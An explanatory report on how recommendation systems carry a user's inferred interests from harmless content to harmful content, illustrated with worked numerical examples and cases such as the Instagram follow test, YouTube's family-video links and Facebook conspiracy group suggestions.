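# How recommendation systems carry preferences from harmless content to harmful content

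## What a recommender learns about a person

A recommender chooses and orders items for a user by predicting how that user will respond. Recommenders fill the main feeds of TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X, and they rely mostly on behaviour, such as which accounts a person follows and which videos they finish or scroll past. Most of that behaviour concerns harmless content, but the recommender uses it to predict how the person will respond to everything the platform can recommend.

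In 2023 reporters at The Wall Street Journal opened Instagram accounts that followed only young gymnasts, cheerleaders and other teenage and preteen influencers. Instagram's video feed served those accounts risqué footage of children and overtly sexual videos of adults, according to the Journal's article, which Fox Business republished as *Instagram’s algorithm delivers toxic video mix to adults who follow children*.

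The accounts hadn't followed anyone for sexual content, so the recommender must have extrapolated from the accounts they did follow. Preference transfer means using signals from one content category to predict a user's interest in another. The preference model is the part of the recommender that makes these predictions. AI researchers also use "preference model" for the reward model that scores a chatbot's answers during training, but here it always means a model of a user's taste.

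### How a feed is made

No platform can run its best model on every post each time someone opens the app, so platforms select posts in stages. Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a fast, rough retrieval step that narrows the catalogue to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each one, and the feed is roughly those candidates sorted by that estimate, highest first.

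X has published much of its code, which makes the stages unusually easy to follow there. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release from the finished timeline back to its inputs. Retrieval gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A ranking model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each post, and a weighted sum turns those predictions into a base score:

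score = w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(reply) + w₃·P(repost) + …

Filters before and after this step remove posts that are too old, already seen by the user, or flagged for safety. A final stage mixes in advertisements. Newer code from X (2026) includes lingering on a post among the actions it predicts. It also gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports, so a post that the user would probably report ranks lower.

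The public code doesn't show how much each action counts. All 30 ranking weights in the 2025 release default to zero, and X has not published the values it uses. This omission matters because the weights can be very unequal. Bekavac and Mayer cite an analysis of the 2023 release in which one reply counted as much as 27 likes.

TikTok's public introduction to its recommendation system describes much the same sequence, but adds that videos must pass moderation before they enter the pool for the For You feed, the app's main screen. A harmful video in the feed has therefore either been missed by moderation or complied with the rules. After that, it competes largely on predicted response, although some platforms also rank a post lower when, for example, a classifier rates it as likely hate speech.

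### Which signals count

Some signals are explicit, such as following an account, liking a video or pressing "Not interested". Others are implicit, such as how long a person watches, whether they reach the end and how quickly they skip. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested both on TikTok with sock puppets, which are test accounts that researchers run to observe what a platform recommends. Each account had one interest (cooking, fitness or sports betting). Its seed, the first activity from which the recommender could infer that interest, was a search on the topic and 25 videos from the results. Software then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching the ones on the topic in full and skipping the rest within two seconds.

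Both kinds of signal changed which videos TikTok showed the accounts. When the researchers later tried to remove the topic from the feeds, pressing "Not interested" usually worked better than skipping videos. TikTok puts that button in the share menu or behind a long press, where many users may never find it.

Researchers have not settled which signal affects recommendations most, and the answer probably goes out of date quickly. Boeker and Urman's audit of TikTok found that following had the strongest effect. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated the audit more than three years later in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* and found that watching had the strongest effect, which grew when a bot watched a video for longer or more than once. Some of the disagreement may come from the method, because the later audit used TikTok's website, where following did not seem to work even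 for accounts that were not bots.

If watching counts for this much, people reveal interests without deciding to. Watch time also measures attention rather than approval, so somebody who keeps watching a disturbing clip out of alarm leaves much the same record as somebody who enjoys it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a similar problem with advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that these succeed when a tiny share of viewers click out of morbid curiosity, and everyone else's disgust goes unrecorded.

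Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years produces data on more than half a million videos. Patterns in that much data can serve as proxies for facts the user never supplied. Some years ago, Netflix customers complained that the company seemed to match thumbnails to their race, and Netflix replied that it does not ask for race. Narayanan thinks both can be true, because viewing habits reflect race closely enough for an algorithm to unintentionally reconstruct something like racial categories.

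### The profile as a list of numbers

A recommender stores what it has inferred about a user as a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. This is the user profile, u. Every item has a vector x of the same length, and the match between them is the inner product

s = u·x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + uₙxₙ

A higher s means a better predicted match. In an invented example, each vector has two numbers. The first is high for videos about exercise, and the second is high for videos about how a body looks. A user who has watched only workout clips might have the profile u = (0.8, 0.6), because many workout clips are partly about appearance.

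| Video | x | s = u·x |
|---|---|---|
| Workout tutorial | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90 |
| Crash-diet clip | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.16 + 0.54 = 0.70 |
| Chess lesson | (0.1, 0.0) | 0.08 + 0.00 = 0.08 |

The crash-diet clip ranks second, far ahead of the chess lesson, though the user has never watched a diet video. The calculation includes nothing that identifies the clip as a different kind of content or a riskier one.

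One classic method for learning these numbers is matrix factorisation, which became prominent through a contest that Netflix launched in 2006 with 100 million film ratings from half a million customers. It starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are empty because nobody has seen more than a small fraction of the catalogue. The algorithm searches for user vectors and film vectors whose inner products are close to the known ratings, then uses the same vectors to predict the missing ones. Given enough ratings, it recovers something like genres, although it is given no descriptions of the films. The positions in the vectors have no labels, so a person would have to add names like "exercise" and "appearance" in the example above afterwards, and there might be no name that fits.

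Matrix factorisation is too slow for billions of posts, so platforms now usually train neural networks to produce the vectors. In the code from X, one network turns a user's engagement history into a user vector, and another turns each post into an item vector. The system uses the inner product of these vectors to select posts from accounts the user does not follow. A larger ranking model then predicts likes, replies and other actions separately, and these predictions determine the order of the posts. Posts that are not selected by the inner product never reach the ranking model by this route.

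A high score is an uncertain prediction about any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Narayanan thinks recommenders are poor at predicting individuals but good in the aggregate, including at matching niche content to people who may be receptive to it. A recommender can therefore be wrong about most of the people to whom it shows a harmful video and still find the few who will watch it.

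### Other people's behaviour, or the item itself

Collaborative filtering predicts a user's taste from the behaviour of users with similar histories. In TikTok's example, if another user has engaged with two of the same videos as you, the system may predict that you will also engage with a third video from that user's history. The method needs no information about what the videos contain. Pure matrix factorisation is also collaborative filtering, since its only input is behaviour.

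Content-based prediction uses an item's title, hashtags, sound or images to find items that resemble what the user liked before. Dean Eckles, a former Facebook data scientist, described such tools to The New York Times for *On Instagram a Jewelry Ad Draws Solicitations for Sex With a 5-Year-Old* (2024). The tools compare a new image with images already on the platform and pick out users who showed interest in the similar ones.

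Most platforms combine content-based models with collaborative filtering. A new post has no audience yet, so the system predicts from its content at first, then relies mainly on people's behaviour as they respond to it. The two methods can link harmless and harmful items for unrelated reasons. A content-based model may link a workout clip to a crash-diet clip because both show lean bodies. Collaborative filtering can link two videos that have nothing visible in common if enough of the same people watched both.

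### Harmless, borderline and harmful content

When weighing evidence, this report treats content as harmful if a stated rule or study classifies it that way, as with promotion of self-harm or violent extremism. Borderline content comes close to breaking a platform's rules but doesn't clearly do so. Harmless content raises neither concern when viewed on its own. Platforms draw similar lines. TikTok, for example, removes videos that violate its guidelines and keeps others out of the For You feed if it considers them unsuitable for a broad audience.

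These categories describe items, but harm depends partly on who is watching. For example, a young woman might make a video about her recovery from an eating disorder and show photographs from when she was ill. The video may encourage one viewer to seek treatment, while another viewer who is currently ill may treat the photographs as a target.

In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, ran TikTok accounts posing as teenagers. *TikTok’s ‘thermonuclear’ algorithm showed self-harm and eating disorder content to vulnerable users*, in The Independent, reported that the Center counted recovery and educational videos together with plainly harmful ones, reasoning that researchers often cannot establish a video's intent and that well-meant content can still distress viewers. TikTok replied that triggering content differs from person to person and that it wanted to leave room for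 people to share their recovery. Both sides accepted that a video's effect depends on the viewer, but they disagreed about how to treat recovery content.

The Center's headline figure, one video about mental health or body image every 39 seconds on average, measures exposure to a subject and includes an unknown share of supportive videos. In a late 2026 test, the same group also counted videos that broke TikTok's own rules, about one in four, according to Clubic's *TikTok recommande des vidéos de looksmaxxing qui vantent des méthodes extrêmes*. This measure is narrower and easier to defend, but it leaves out videos the rules permit, however badly they affect a particular viewer.

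Judging harm by the viewer instead of the item creates its own problems. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) ask what a platform should do if it can infer that a user has an eating disorder, research links dieting videos to bad outcomes for such people, and the user wants the videos anyway. Protecting that user means overriding a stated wish and inferring an illness the user may never have disclosed.

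### Transfer, drift and amplification

People who say that a recommender "leads" users to harmful content may mean any of three things. In transfer, the recommender uses a harmless interest to make a prediction about something else at a single moment. In drift, the mix of content a user receives changes over time. In amplification, users are exposed to more of a kind of content than they would be under a stated baseline. Each can occur without the others, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the rest.

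To show transfer, a researcher has to compare the feeds of accounts that differ only in the harmless content they start with, before any of them engages with harmful material. For the Instagram case, a good comparison would be an equally new account that follows adult gymnasts. Two accounts that behave identically still receive somewhat different videos, and Mosnar and colleagues ran matched pairs of bots to measure that noise. Meta objected that the Journal's tests manufactured an experience unlike that of ordinary users. This is a fair objection to claims about how common the result is, but a much weaker one to the claim that the recommender made the inference at all.

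Measuring drift requires checking the same account repeatedly and running a control over the same days, because the supply of videos also changes. Kaplan and colleagues compared their TikTok accounts with two kinds of control, one that had already scrolled past 200 videos without watching any and one that was brand new. A shift that also appears in the controls cannot come from an interest in fitness. They also copied an account's viewing history onto several new accounts and then made the copies behave differently, so they could attribute any later difference between the feeds to that behaviour. Without a method like this, it is hard to separate what the recommender did from what the user did, because each responds to the other.

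Amplification can only be measured against a baseline, and choosing one is hard. Stray and colleagues point out that many definitions of "amplified" mean no more than "shown". Suppose that 6% of the videos in a user's feed promote crash diets. If such videos make up 2% of everything on the platform, the feed amplifies them threefold. If they made up 10% of what the user chose to watch last month, the same feed shows proportionally fewer of them than the user chose. The platform-wide share can also mislead, because someone who floods the platform with diet spam raises that share and so lowers the measured amplification, even while users see more crash-diet videos.

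A chronological feed is a plausible baseline for X, whose feed was originally chronological. YouTube has no equivalent, since a list of every new upload in chronological order would be useless to almost everyone. Researchers studying amplification there have to choose a comparison, perhaps the user's own history or a feed without personalisation, and a different choice can reverse the finding.

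## How a shared audience links harmless and harmful content

Collaborative filtering relies on co-engagement, which occurs when many of the same people engage with two different things. In Wired's *Up Next* (2018), Renée DiResta, who researches online propaganda, writes that she had used a Pinterest account for years to collect things like recipes and party ideas. Then, for a disinformation project, she spent one night clicking through a board of anti-Islamic memes made by fake personas linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. For weeks afterwards, Pinterest showed her far-right videos and Russian-language craft projects.

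A system that compared images and captions might have connected the memes to the videos, but probably not to the crafts. DiResta's explanation is that other people who spent time with the memes had also enjoyed the crafts. Here an interest in harmful content led to both harmful and harmless suggestions, but the same inference can also start from an interest in something harmless.

### From one follow to a prediction

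A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1% engage with a harmful category of content, H. It also has two harmless topics: A, a niche with 10,000 followers, and B, a mainstream subject with 400,000. The platform records who engages with what, so it can count how many followers of each topic also engage with H.

| Group | People | Engage with H | Share | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 1 |
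| Followers of A | 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 8 |
| Followers of B | 400,000 | 4,400 | 1.1% | 1.1 |

Lift is the rate of engagement with H within a group, divided by the rate among all users:

lift(A, H) = P(H | A) / P(H) = 0.08 / 0.01 = 8

If A had no connection with H, about 100 of its followers would engage with H anyway. In the example, 800 do.

When a new user follows only A, the recommender's best estimate of their interest in H is 8%, the rate among A's followers. That is eight times its estimate for a user with no history. The estimate is reasonable for the group, but 9,200 of A's 10,000 followers never engaged with H, and the new user probably won't either.

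Large recommenders usually train models on records of behaviour instead of calculating lift for every pair of topics from those records. The models tend to reproduce the same associations.

Following B barely changes the prediction of whether someone will engage with H, because B's followers engage with H at almost the same rate as everyone else. But people who engage with H are far more likely to follow B than A, because B is so big. In the example, 4,400 of them follow B and only 800 follow A. A journalist who interviewed them would hear about B far more often than A, and might mistakenly conclude that B leads people to H.

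Lift is also the same in both directions. Of the 10,000 people who engage with H, 8% follow A, compared with 1% of all users, which again gives a lift of 8. Lift therefore supports recommending A to people who engage with H as strongly as it supports recommending H to followers of A. This matters a great deal if A consists of videos of children, though it may not if A is a hobby.

Instagram's staff calculated a similar ratio, starting from harmful accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025) describes an internal report from 2019 that the US Federal Trade Commission presented in court. Minors made up 27% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", its term for accounts it had identified as predatory towards children, compared with 7% of those it recommended to adults in general. The ratio is about 3.9, and Norring (2026), in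 testimony to the US Senate, quoted internal documents that put it at "nearly four times". Over three months, Instagram recommended 2 million minors' accounts to groomers.

This ratio is based on recommendations rather than engagement, so it measures what the recommender did with the overlap, not the overlap itself. Shared friends or locations might partly explain the ratio. Still, this is a rare case in which a platform's own data, with a baseline, show a recommender sending a harmful audience towards accounts that may have been entirely ordinary.

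### How an 8% chance can come first

An 8% chance sounds too low to put a video at the top of anyone's feed. Whether it does depends on what the platform ranks by. Suppose that it ranks by expected watch time, which is the chance that the user watches a video multiplied by how long they would then watch. The newcomer who follows only A might have these candidates, again with invented numbers:

| Video | Chance of watching | Seconds if watched | Expected seconds |
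|---|---|---|---|
| Clip from category H | 8% | 60 | 4.8 |
| Clip about topic A | 30% | 12 | 3.6 |
| Popular comedy clip | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |

The harmful clip ranks first, although 92% of people in the newcomer's position would skip it, because the other 8% would watch for a full minute. It would stay first as long as that 8% watched for more than 45 seconds on average. For somebody who follows only B, the clip's expected watch time would be 1.1% × 60 seconds, or 0.66 seconds, and it would probably appear far down the feed.

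This formula counts a person who skips the clip as zero, whether they were bored or appalled. Some platforms subtract points for bad reactions, as X does for blocks and reports. If the platform expected 2% of viewers to report the harmful clip and subtracted 100 seconds per expected report, the clip's score would fall from 4.8 to 2.8, behind the clip about A. The penalty only works if people report what they dislike, and most people who dislike a video probably scroll past it without reporting it.

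### The same link in vectors

Models that use vectors, such as matrix factorisation, make the same inference without counting pairs. If 800 people engaged with both A and H, each of them needs a profile that scores highly with both. This is easiest when the two kinds of clip have similar vectors, so training tends to move those vectors closer together.

In an invented example, each vector has two numbers. The first is high for content with mainstream appeal, and the second is high for content that matches whatever A's audience has in common. A new user's profile starts at (0, 0), so every video scores zero. The user then likes one harmless clip about A with the vector (0.4, 0.9), and this simple system makes that vector the user's profile.

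| Video | x | s = u·x |
|---|---|---|
| The harmless clip itself | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.16 + 0.81 = 0.97 |
| Harmful clip | (0.1, 1.0) | 0.04 + 0.90 = 0.94 |
| Mainstream clip | (1.0, 0.1) | 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.49 |

After a single like, the harmful clip scores almost as high as the clip the user chose, and nearly twice as high as the mainstream one.

A little more history can undo this. Suppose the user also likes the mainstream clip, and the system sets the profile to the average of the two liked clips, (0.7, 0.5). The harmful clip now scores 0.07 + 0.50 = 0.57 and the mainstream clip scores 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75, reversing their order. Real systems update profiles in more complicated ways, such as giving recent behaviour more weight, but more history should still be able to have this effect. The inference from A to H is strongest for accounts that are new or have very narrow interests, and test accounts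 are usually both.

### Why niche interests are stronger evidence

In the Wall Street Journal article that Fox Business republished, Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, said that "niche content provides a much stronger signal than general interest content." This is partly because the more popular a topic is, the lower its maximum lift. Even if all 10,000 people who engage with H followed B, they would be only 2.5% of B's 400,000 followers, so B's lift can't exceed 2.5. If the same 10,000 people were exactly the followers of A, 100% of A's followers would engage with H, and the lift would be 100. In general, if a share p of all users follow a topic, its lift can't exceed 1/p.

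A small audience allows a high lift but doesn't make it likely. Most niches are presumably about as related to H as B is, so knowing that a person follows one would barely help a recommender predict their interest in H.

Very small audiences also produce accidental links. If many topics unrelated to H had 100 followers each, an average of one follower per topic would engage with H. By chance alone, about one topic in thirteen would have three or more such followers, and so an apparent lift of at least 3. A platform with a huge number of small topics would contain many of these false associations unless its engineers corrected for sample size. An odd recommendation may therefore reflect a real overlap between two audiences or just noise, and an outsider who sees it once can't tell which.

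### Conspiracy groups on Facebook

DiResta's best-known example began in 2015, when she joined anti-vaccine groups on Facebook to study them while campaigning for a California bill to end vaccine opt-outs. According to Molloy in *The machinery of modern propaganda*, the site then suggested groups about the flat earth, Pizzagate and QAnon. Pizzagate was the false claim that prominent Democrats ran a child-trafficking ring from a pizza parlour in Washington, and QAnon was a broader conspiracy theory that followed it. DiResta hadn't searched for any of these. The suggestions must have continued until at least 2017, when QAnon began.

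In the Frontline interview *Renee DiResta*, DiResta recalls that Facebook offered her Pizzagate groups before she had heard of Pizzagate. She attributes this to collaborative filtering. Enough people interested in chemtrails (the belief that aircraft trails are deliberately sprayed chemicals) and the flat earth were also interested in Pizzagate and anti-vaccine content, so Facebook suggested all of these topics to people who had shown interest in some of them.

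DiResta does not think the system was making a mistake. In her Yale Review essay *Computational Propaganda*, she points out that the same method offers healthy recipes to people who save fitness posts, since people who care about fitness often care about diet. She writes that belief in one conspiracy theory is the best predictor of belief in another. If so, someone who believes the 9/11 attacks were an inside job will probably be interested in Pizzagate, and the system's prediction is accurate. She objects to a platform offering people such material unprompted because they are likely to be receptive to it. Making the recommender more accurate would not answer that objection, and might make the problem worse.

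The case is weaker evidence for a path from harmless content, because DiResta's account started in anti-vaccine groups, which many people would already call harmful, and flat-earth groups are arguably less dangerous. DiResta also says that people in groups about natural parenting or organic food received suggestions for anti-vaccine groups because they resembled those groups' members, who were mostly women. This example fits better because a shared audience links a harmless interest to a harmful group, but she gives no figures for it.

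DiResta's evidence came from an ordinary account that she used for research, and she calls it "very anecdotal". From outside, she could see that an anti-vaccine group was growing, but not whether its new members had searched for it or had come through a recommendation. The details also vary between tellings. In an interview with BloombergQuint, she says much the same sequence of suggestions happened on Twitter.

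Another possible explanation is that Facebook suggested a fast-growing QAnon group to people regardless of which groups they already belonged to. In UBC Okanagan's *Interview with Renée DiResta*, DiResta says that the recommendations responded to factors such as high engagement within a group and rapid membership growth. A second account that joined only gardening groups would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but DiResta does not describe one.

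According to an internal Facebook presentation from 2016, which drew on work by the company's researcher Monica Lee, Facebook's recommendation tools produced 64% of all joins to extremist groups. This is strong evidence that recommendations brought people into such groups. But the figure doesn't show what those people had been interested in beforehand, and it is harder to interpret without the equivalent figure for ordinary groups. If recommendations also produced 64% of joins to gardening groups, they were helping extremist groups no more than ordinary ones.

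In January 2021 Facebook announced that it would stop recommending political and civic groups (Marketplace, 2021), but health groups remained a problem. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, collected data from a panel of 3,156 Facebook users between mid-November and the start of May. It found that Facebook had recommended 31 groups or pages containing anti-vaccine or anti-mask propaganda and misinformation about the pandemic. Facebook recommended at least seven of them after a crackdown it announced in February. The count covers groups and pages, so it can't show how many people received the recommendations.

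### Family videos on YouTube

The best-known map of such links was a by-product of research that Jonas Kaiser, Yasodora Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch were doing in 2019 on the structure of YouTube in Brazil. They started with 451 channels, including political channels, conspiracy channels and the 250 most popular ones. They added the channels that the owners of those channels promoted, which gave them 1,851 starting points (Kaiser and Rauchfleisch, 2019, *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole*). From each starting point, they followed YouTube's lists of related channels for five steps, which produced a network of 12,341 channels.

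Community-detection software divided the network into clusters. One of the largest consisted of sexually suggestive channels, some of which appeared to feature teenagers. The researchers collected the top 20 recommendations for each of that cluster's most-viewed videos. These led to another community, made up mostly of channels with videos of small children. Some of the videos seemed to come from the children themselves or from their parents. Most of the videos the researchers inspected did not appear to break US law, although some broke YouTube's rules.

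A ten-year-old girl and a friend uploaded a home video of themselves playing in a backyard pool. It reached 400,000 views, according to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. Researchers concluded that YouTube's recommender had learned, partly from users who sought out suggestive images of children, to offer videos like this one to other people who watched sexual content.

The children's videos were harmless on their own, so this case runs in the opposite direction from the example with A and H. The harm came from the audience the recommender found for them and from showing dozens of them in a row. Because lift is symmetrical, the same overlap could also lead viewers of family videos to the suggestive channels. The researchers did not test whether this happened with real viewers.

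More than half of the channels in the network could eventually reach the cluster through recommendations, but most were more than ten steps away. Routes could be longer than the five steps of the crawl because a channel might connect to the cluster only through many others. The fact that the cluster can be reached gets more attention than its distance. If a viewer had a one in five chance of choosing the right link at each step, they would complete a particular ten-step route about once in ten million attempts. Real viewers don't click at random and there may be many routes, so this isn't an estimate of how many people arrived, but it shows why "can be reached" is a weak claim on its own.

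The crawl had other limits. It followed links between channels and videos without building up a viewing history, so it shows what YouTube's system connected, not what it predicted for any particular user. YouTube also said that people rarely clicked on channel recommendations. Kaiser and colleagues had included these partly because they were less noisy than video recommendations, which the team had also followed thousands of times. The map also does not show what caused a link. Shared viewers are the most likely explanation, but similar titles or images could have contributed.

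The researchers were not looking for the videos of children. They had chosen their starting channels for politics and popularity, and they inspected only about 3,000 of the channels closely. They found roughly 50 channels that led to the videos, and attributed the discovery to luck.

The finding is now almost impossible to check. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch chose not to write a conventional paper because peer review would have taken about a year and publishing a repeatable method would also have given abusers a guide. They gave their data to the newspaper and reported the channels they had identified to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. YouTube removed the "related channels" feature while the newspaper was seeking comment, saying that few people used it.

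YouTube denied that its recommender had a rabbit-hole effect. After the newspaper alerted the company, the recommender stopped linking some of the videos to one another, which YouTube said was probably the result of routine adjustments. YouTube agreed to limit recommendations on videos that it thought put children at risk. The researchers said that switching off recommendations for all videos of children would have prevented the problem from recurring, but YouTube refused to do this because creators depended on the traffic. MIT Technology Review's *YouTube’s algorithm makes it easy for pedophiles to find more videos* noted that these creators included family vloggers with millions of followers.

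### The Instagram follow test

Before the Wall Street Journal tested Instagram in 2023, its reporters had noticed that the thousands of followers of young gymnasts, cheerleaders and influencers often included large numbers of adult men, and that many of the followers had also shown an interest in sexual content. These followers are the overlap between A and H. The reporters wanted to know whether Instagram would use that overlap to recommend sexual content to somebody who had followed only the children.

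The test accounts were set up as adult users on newly bought devices, so that earlier activity could not influence the results. At first, the accounts followed only the young people. This was enough for Instagram to start recommending videos from accounts that promoted adult sexual content. When the test accounts also followed some of the young people's other followers, the recommendations became more disturbing, with pornography alongside videos that sexualised children.

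Only the first of the test's two stages had a harmless starting point. By the second, the accounts had connected to people who might already have been engaging with harmful content, so it is much less surprising that their recommendations got worse. Descriptions of the test that merge the stages make the jump from harmless follows look larger than it was.

Gymnastics is innocuous, but experts the Journal consulted said Meta's systems had detected that some users who follow preteen girls will engage with videos that sexualise children, and so recommended such videos to other users who follow preteen girls. Stray made his remark about niche signals in this context. What the adult accounts followed was even narrower than a niche, because they followed only young people, whereas a relative or a teammate's parent might follow one or two young gymnasts among hundreds of other accounts. Few ordinary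 users follow only young people, and a high proportion of those who do may well be the men the reporters had noticed.

Meta's objection that the test was manufactured therefore has some merit. As the vector example suggests, one or two mainstream interests might have been enough to change the recommendations, and Meta said that the prevalence of inappropriate content on Instagram was low. But some adults do follow large numbers of children and little else, and recommending this material to them would be most dangerous.

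The Canadian Centre for Child Protection ran similar tests and got similar results. In August 2023, the Journal told Meta what it had found, and both organisations were still seeing such recommendations in the months that followed. The repeated results make an accident or a brief fault less likely, but they don't make up for the published test's lack of control accounts and of a count of how many recommended videos were sexual.

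The New York Times came closer to a controlled comparison in 2024, although it tested advertisements. Its reporters paid Instagram to promote photographs of a children's top and necklace. Some photographs showed a five-year-old girl wearing the items, with her face turned away, and others showed the items alone. The reporters aimed both versions at people interested in topics such as childhood and dance, an audience that Meta estimated to be 68% women. In one group of tests, men made up 64% of those who saw the items alone and 95% of those who saw the child.

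Meta blamed the low quality of the advertisements, which had no text and came from new accounts. Piotr Sapiezynski, who tests algorithms at Northeastern University, replied that this could not explain the difference between the two versions, since both had these flaws. He thought competition among advertisers made women expensive to reach, so the system showed the advertisements to men likely to engage. Competition may explain why even the advertisement with only the necklace went mostly to men, but not the jump to 95%.

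The system must have been responding to the child in the picture, perhaps through image-classification software, so co-engagement was probably not the only link. But there was also some sign of a shared audience. Of the men who interacted with the advertisements, about three dozen followed child influencers the newspaper had previously studied, and nearly 100 followed accounts that featured or advertised pornography.

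Shortly before Instagram launched Reels, its video feed, in 2020, Meta's safety staff warned that it would chain videos of children together with inappropriate content. Vaishnavi J, Meta's former head of youth policy, said their review offered two options: improve the detection of harmful content, or stop recommending any videos of children. According to J, Meta adopted neither at the time. Samantha Stetson, a Meta vice president, disputed that the company had neglected child safety and said it had tested Reels for nearly a year with a robust set of controls.

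Better detection would have removed more of H. Ending recommendations of children's videos, much as the researchers wanted YouTube to do, would have protected the children from an unwanted audience. But it would not have stopped Instagram from using a person's follows to predict an interest in adult sexual content, as it did in the first stage of the Journal's test. Current and former employees told the Journal that preventing this would require significant changes to the algorithms that also drive engagement for normal users. Company documents showed that safety staff were broadly barred from making changes that would measurably reduce the number of daily users.

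### What has changed since

Soon after the article appeared, nine members of Congress wrote to Meta to ask whether Instagram's algorithms associate content about children with sexualised content (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2023). They also quoted Meta's account of its recent enforcement, which included action against more than 4 million additional Reels a month and the removal of 500,000 accounts in August 2023 for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Removals on this scale reduce the amount of harmful material available to recommend, but they do not show whether the algorithms link the two kinds of content, and any such link could persist for the material that remains.

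Other changes do restrict the links between accounts. Meta told Bloomberg Law that technology it introduced in 2021 identifies adults who have behaved suspiciously, for example by getting blocked by a teenager, and stops recommending these adults and teenagers to each other. The Journal ran its test later with new accounts, which may have had no suspicious behaviour to detect. Under rules described in Meta's *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026), teenagers can no longer follow accounts that regularly share age-inappropriate content, and those accounts can't follow teenagers.

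In August 2026 a New Mexico judge went further, ruling that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay $567 million and to stop recommending any account that belongs to a user under 18, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*. The state had also asked for changes to the algorithms, arguing that they create harmful feedback loops, but the judge refused. Such an order would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

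In *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, Hutchinson (2 December 2026) reported that Instagram lets American teenagers opt out of its algorithm, the first change under a separate settlement over social media harms.

Most of these measures apply to teenagers' accounts. The Journal's test accounts belonged to adults, so an opt-out for teenagers would not have changed their feeds. Parents run the accounts of many child influencers, and a rule for under-18s' accounts may not cover them. The measures also do not prevent the recommender from connecting other subjects. *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account* (Harrison Dupré, November 2026) describes how a reporter searched for neutral terms about Judaism and found antisemitic conspiracy theories in the account's main feed within 20 minutes, although the reporter had also tapped on some hateful posts in the search results.

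## How models apply a user's profile to new kinds of content

Co-engagement can link a harmless topic to a harmful video only after enough people have engaged with both. A new video has no such record, and a new user has no history on the platform. Recommenders still make predictions in both cases, using data about similar items, similar people or the same person's behaviour elsewhere.

### A video that nobody has watched

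For a new video, a recommender can fall back on content-based prediction. This uses a content encoder, a neural network that turns an item's sound, images or text into a vector, with similar items getting similar vectors. *Generalized User Representations for Transfer Learning* (Fazelnia, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Spotify turns each track's audio into 80 numbers. Spotify also computes another 80 numbers from the playlists that include the track, but these are of little use for a track that nobody has added to a playlist.

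Whether two items count as similar depends on which features the encoder captures. In an invented example, the encoder represents each clip as a vector of three numbers. The third number is positive if the clip encourages extreme dieting and negative if the clip warns against it.

| Clip | Exercise | Food and weight | Stance on extreme dieting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness clip | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
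| Extreme-dieting clip | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Warning about extreme dieting | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. For the fitness clip and the extreme-dieting clip it is

(0.40 + 0.40 + 0.00) / (0.943 × 0.964) = 0.88

The clip that encourages extreme dieting and the clip that warns against it are equally close to the fitness clip. The two dieting clips are the closest pair of all, at 0.91, because they share a subject and the encoder gives stance little weight.

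Engineers could train an encoder that gives stance more weight. If the two dieting clips had third numbers of 1.0 and −1.0 instead of 0.2 and −0.2, their similarity to each other would fall from 0.91 to −0.06. But they would still be equally similar to the fitness clip, now at 0.62, because the fitness clip takes no position on extreme dieting. A better encoder can separate the harmful clip from the warning, but a history of fitness clips doesn't indicate which of them to recommend.

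Real encoders also seem to register subject more strongly than stance. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) built artificial viewing histories that covered one political subject from one side. For abortion, videos on the same subject from the opposing side had an average similarity to the history of 0.61, while videos from the same side on other subjects averaged 0.33. The figures were 0.54 and 0.35 for both immigration and elections. When all the candidate videos were about the same subject, the encoder favoured the side that matched the history, so the vectors contained some information about stance.

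Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for dieting videos. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) warns that recommenders may associate content that promotes eating disorders with content about recovery, which is what one would expect from the example.

### From one domain to another

Engineers call the wider problem cross-domain recommendation. The system uses data about a person from a source domain to make predictions in a target domain. The two domains can be separate platforms or two categories on the same platform. *A Comprehensive Survey on Cross-Domain Recommendation* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who is new to a music service but has a long history on a video platform.

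One standard method relies on shared users, who are active in both domains. Each shared user has a profile u_S in the source domain and another, u_T, in the target domain. The system can't compare these directly because the positions in the two vectors mean different things. Instead, it learns a function f that converts the first profile into the second, choosing the f that makes the total error across shared users as small as possible:

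Σ ‖f(u_S) − u_T‖²

For a person with no history in the target domain, the system calculates f(u_S) and uses it as their profile. The predicted match with an item x is f(u_S)·x.

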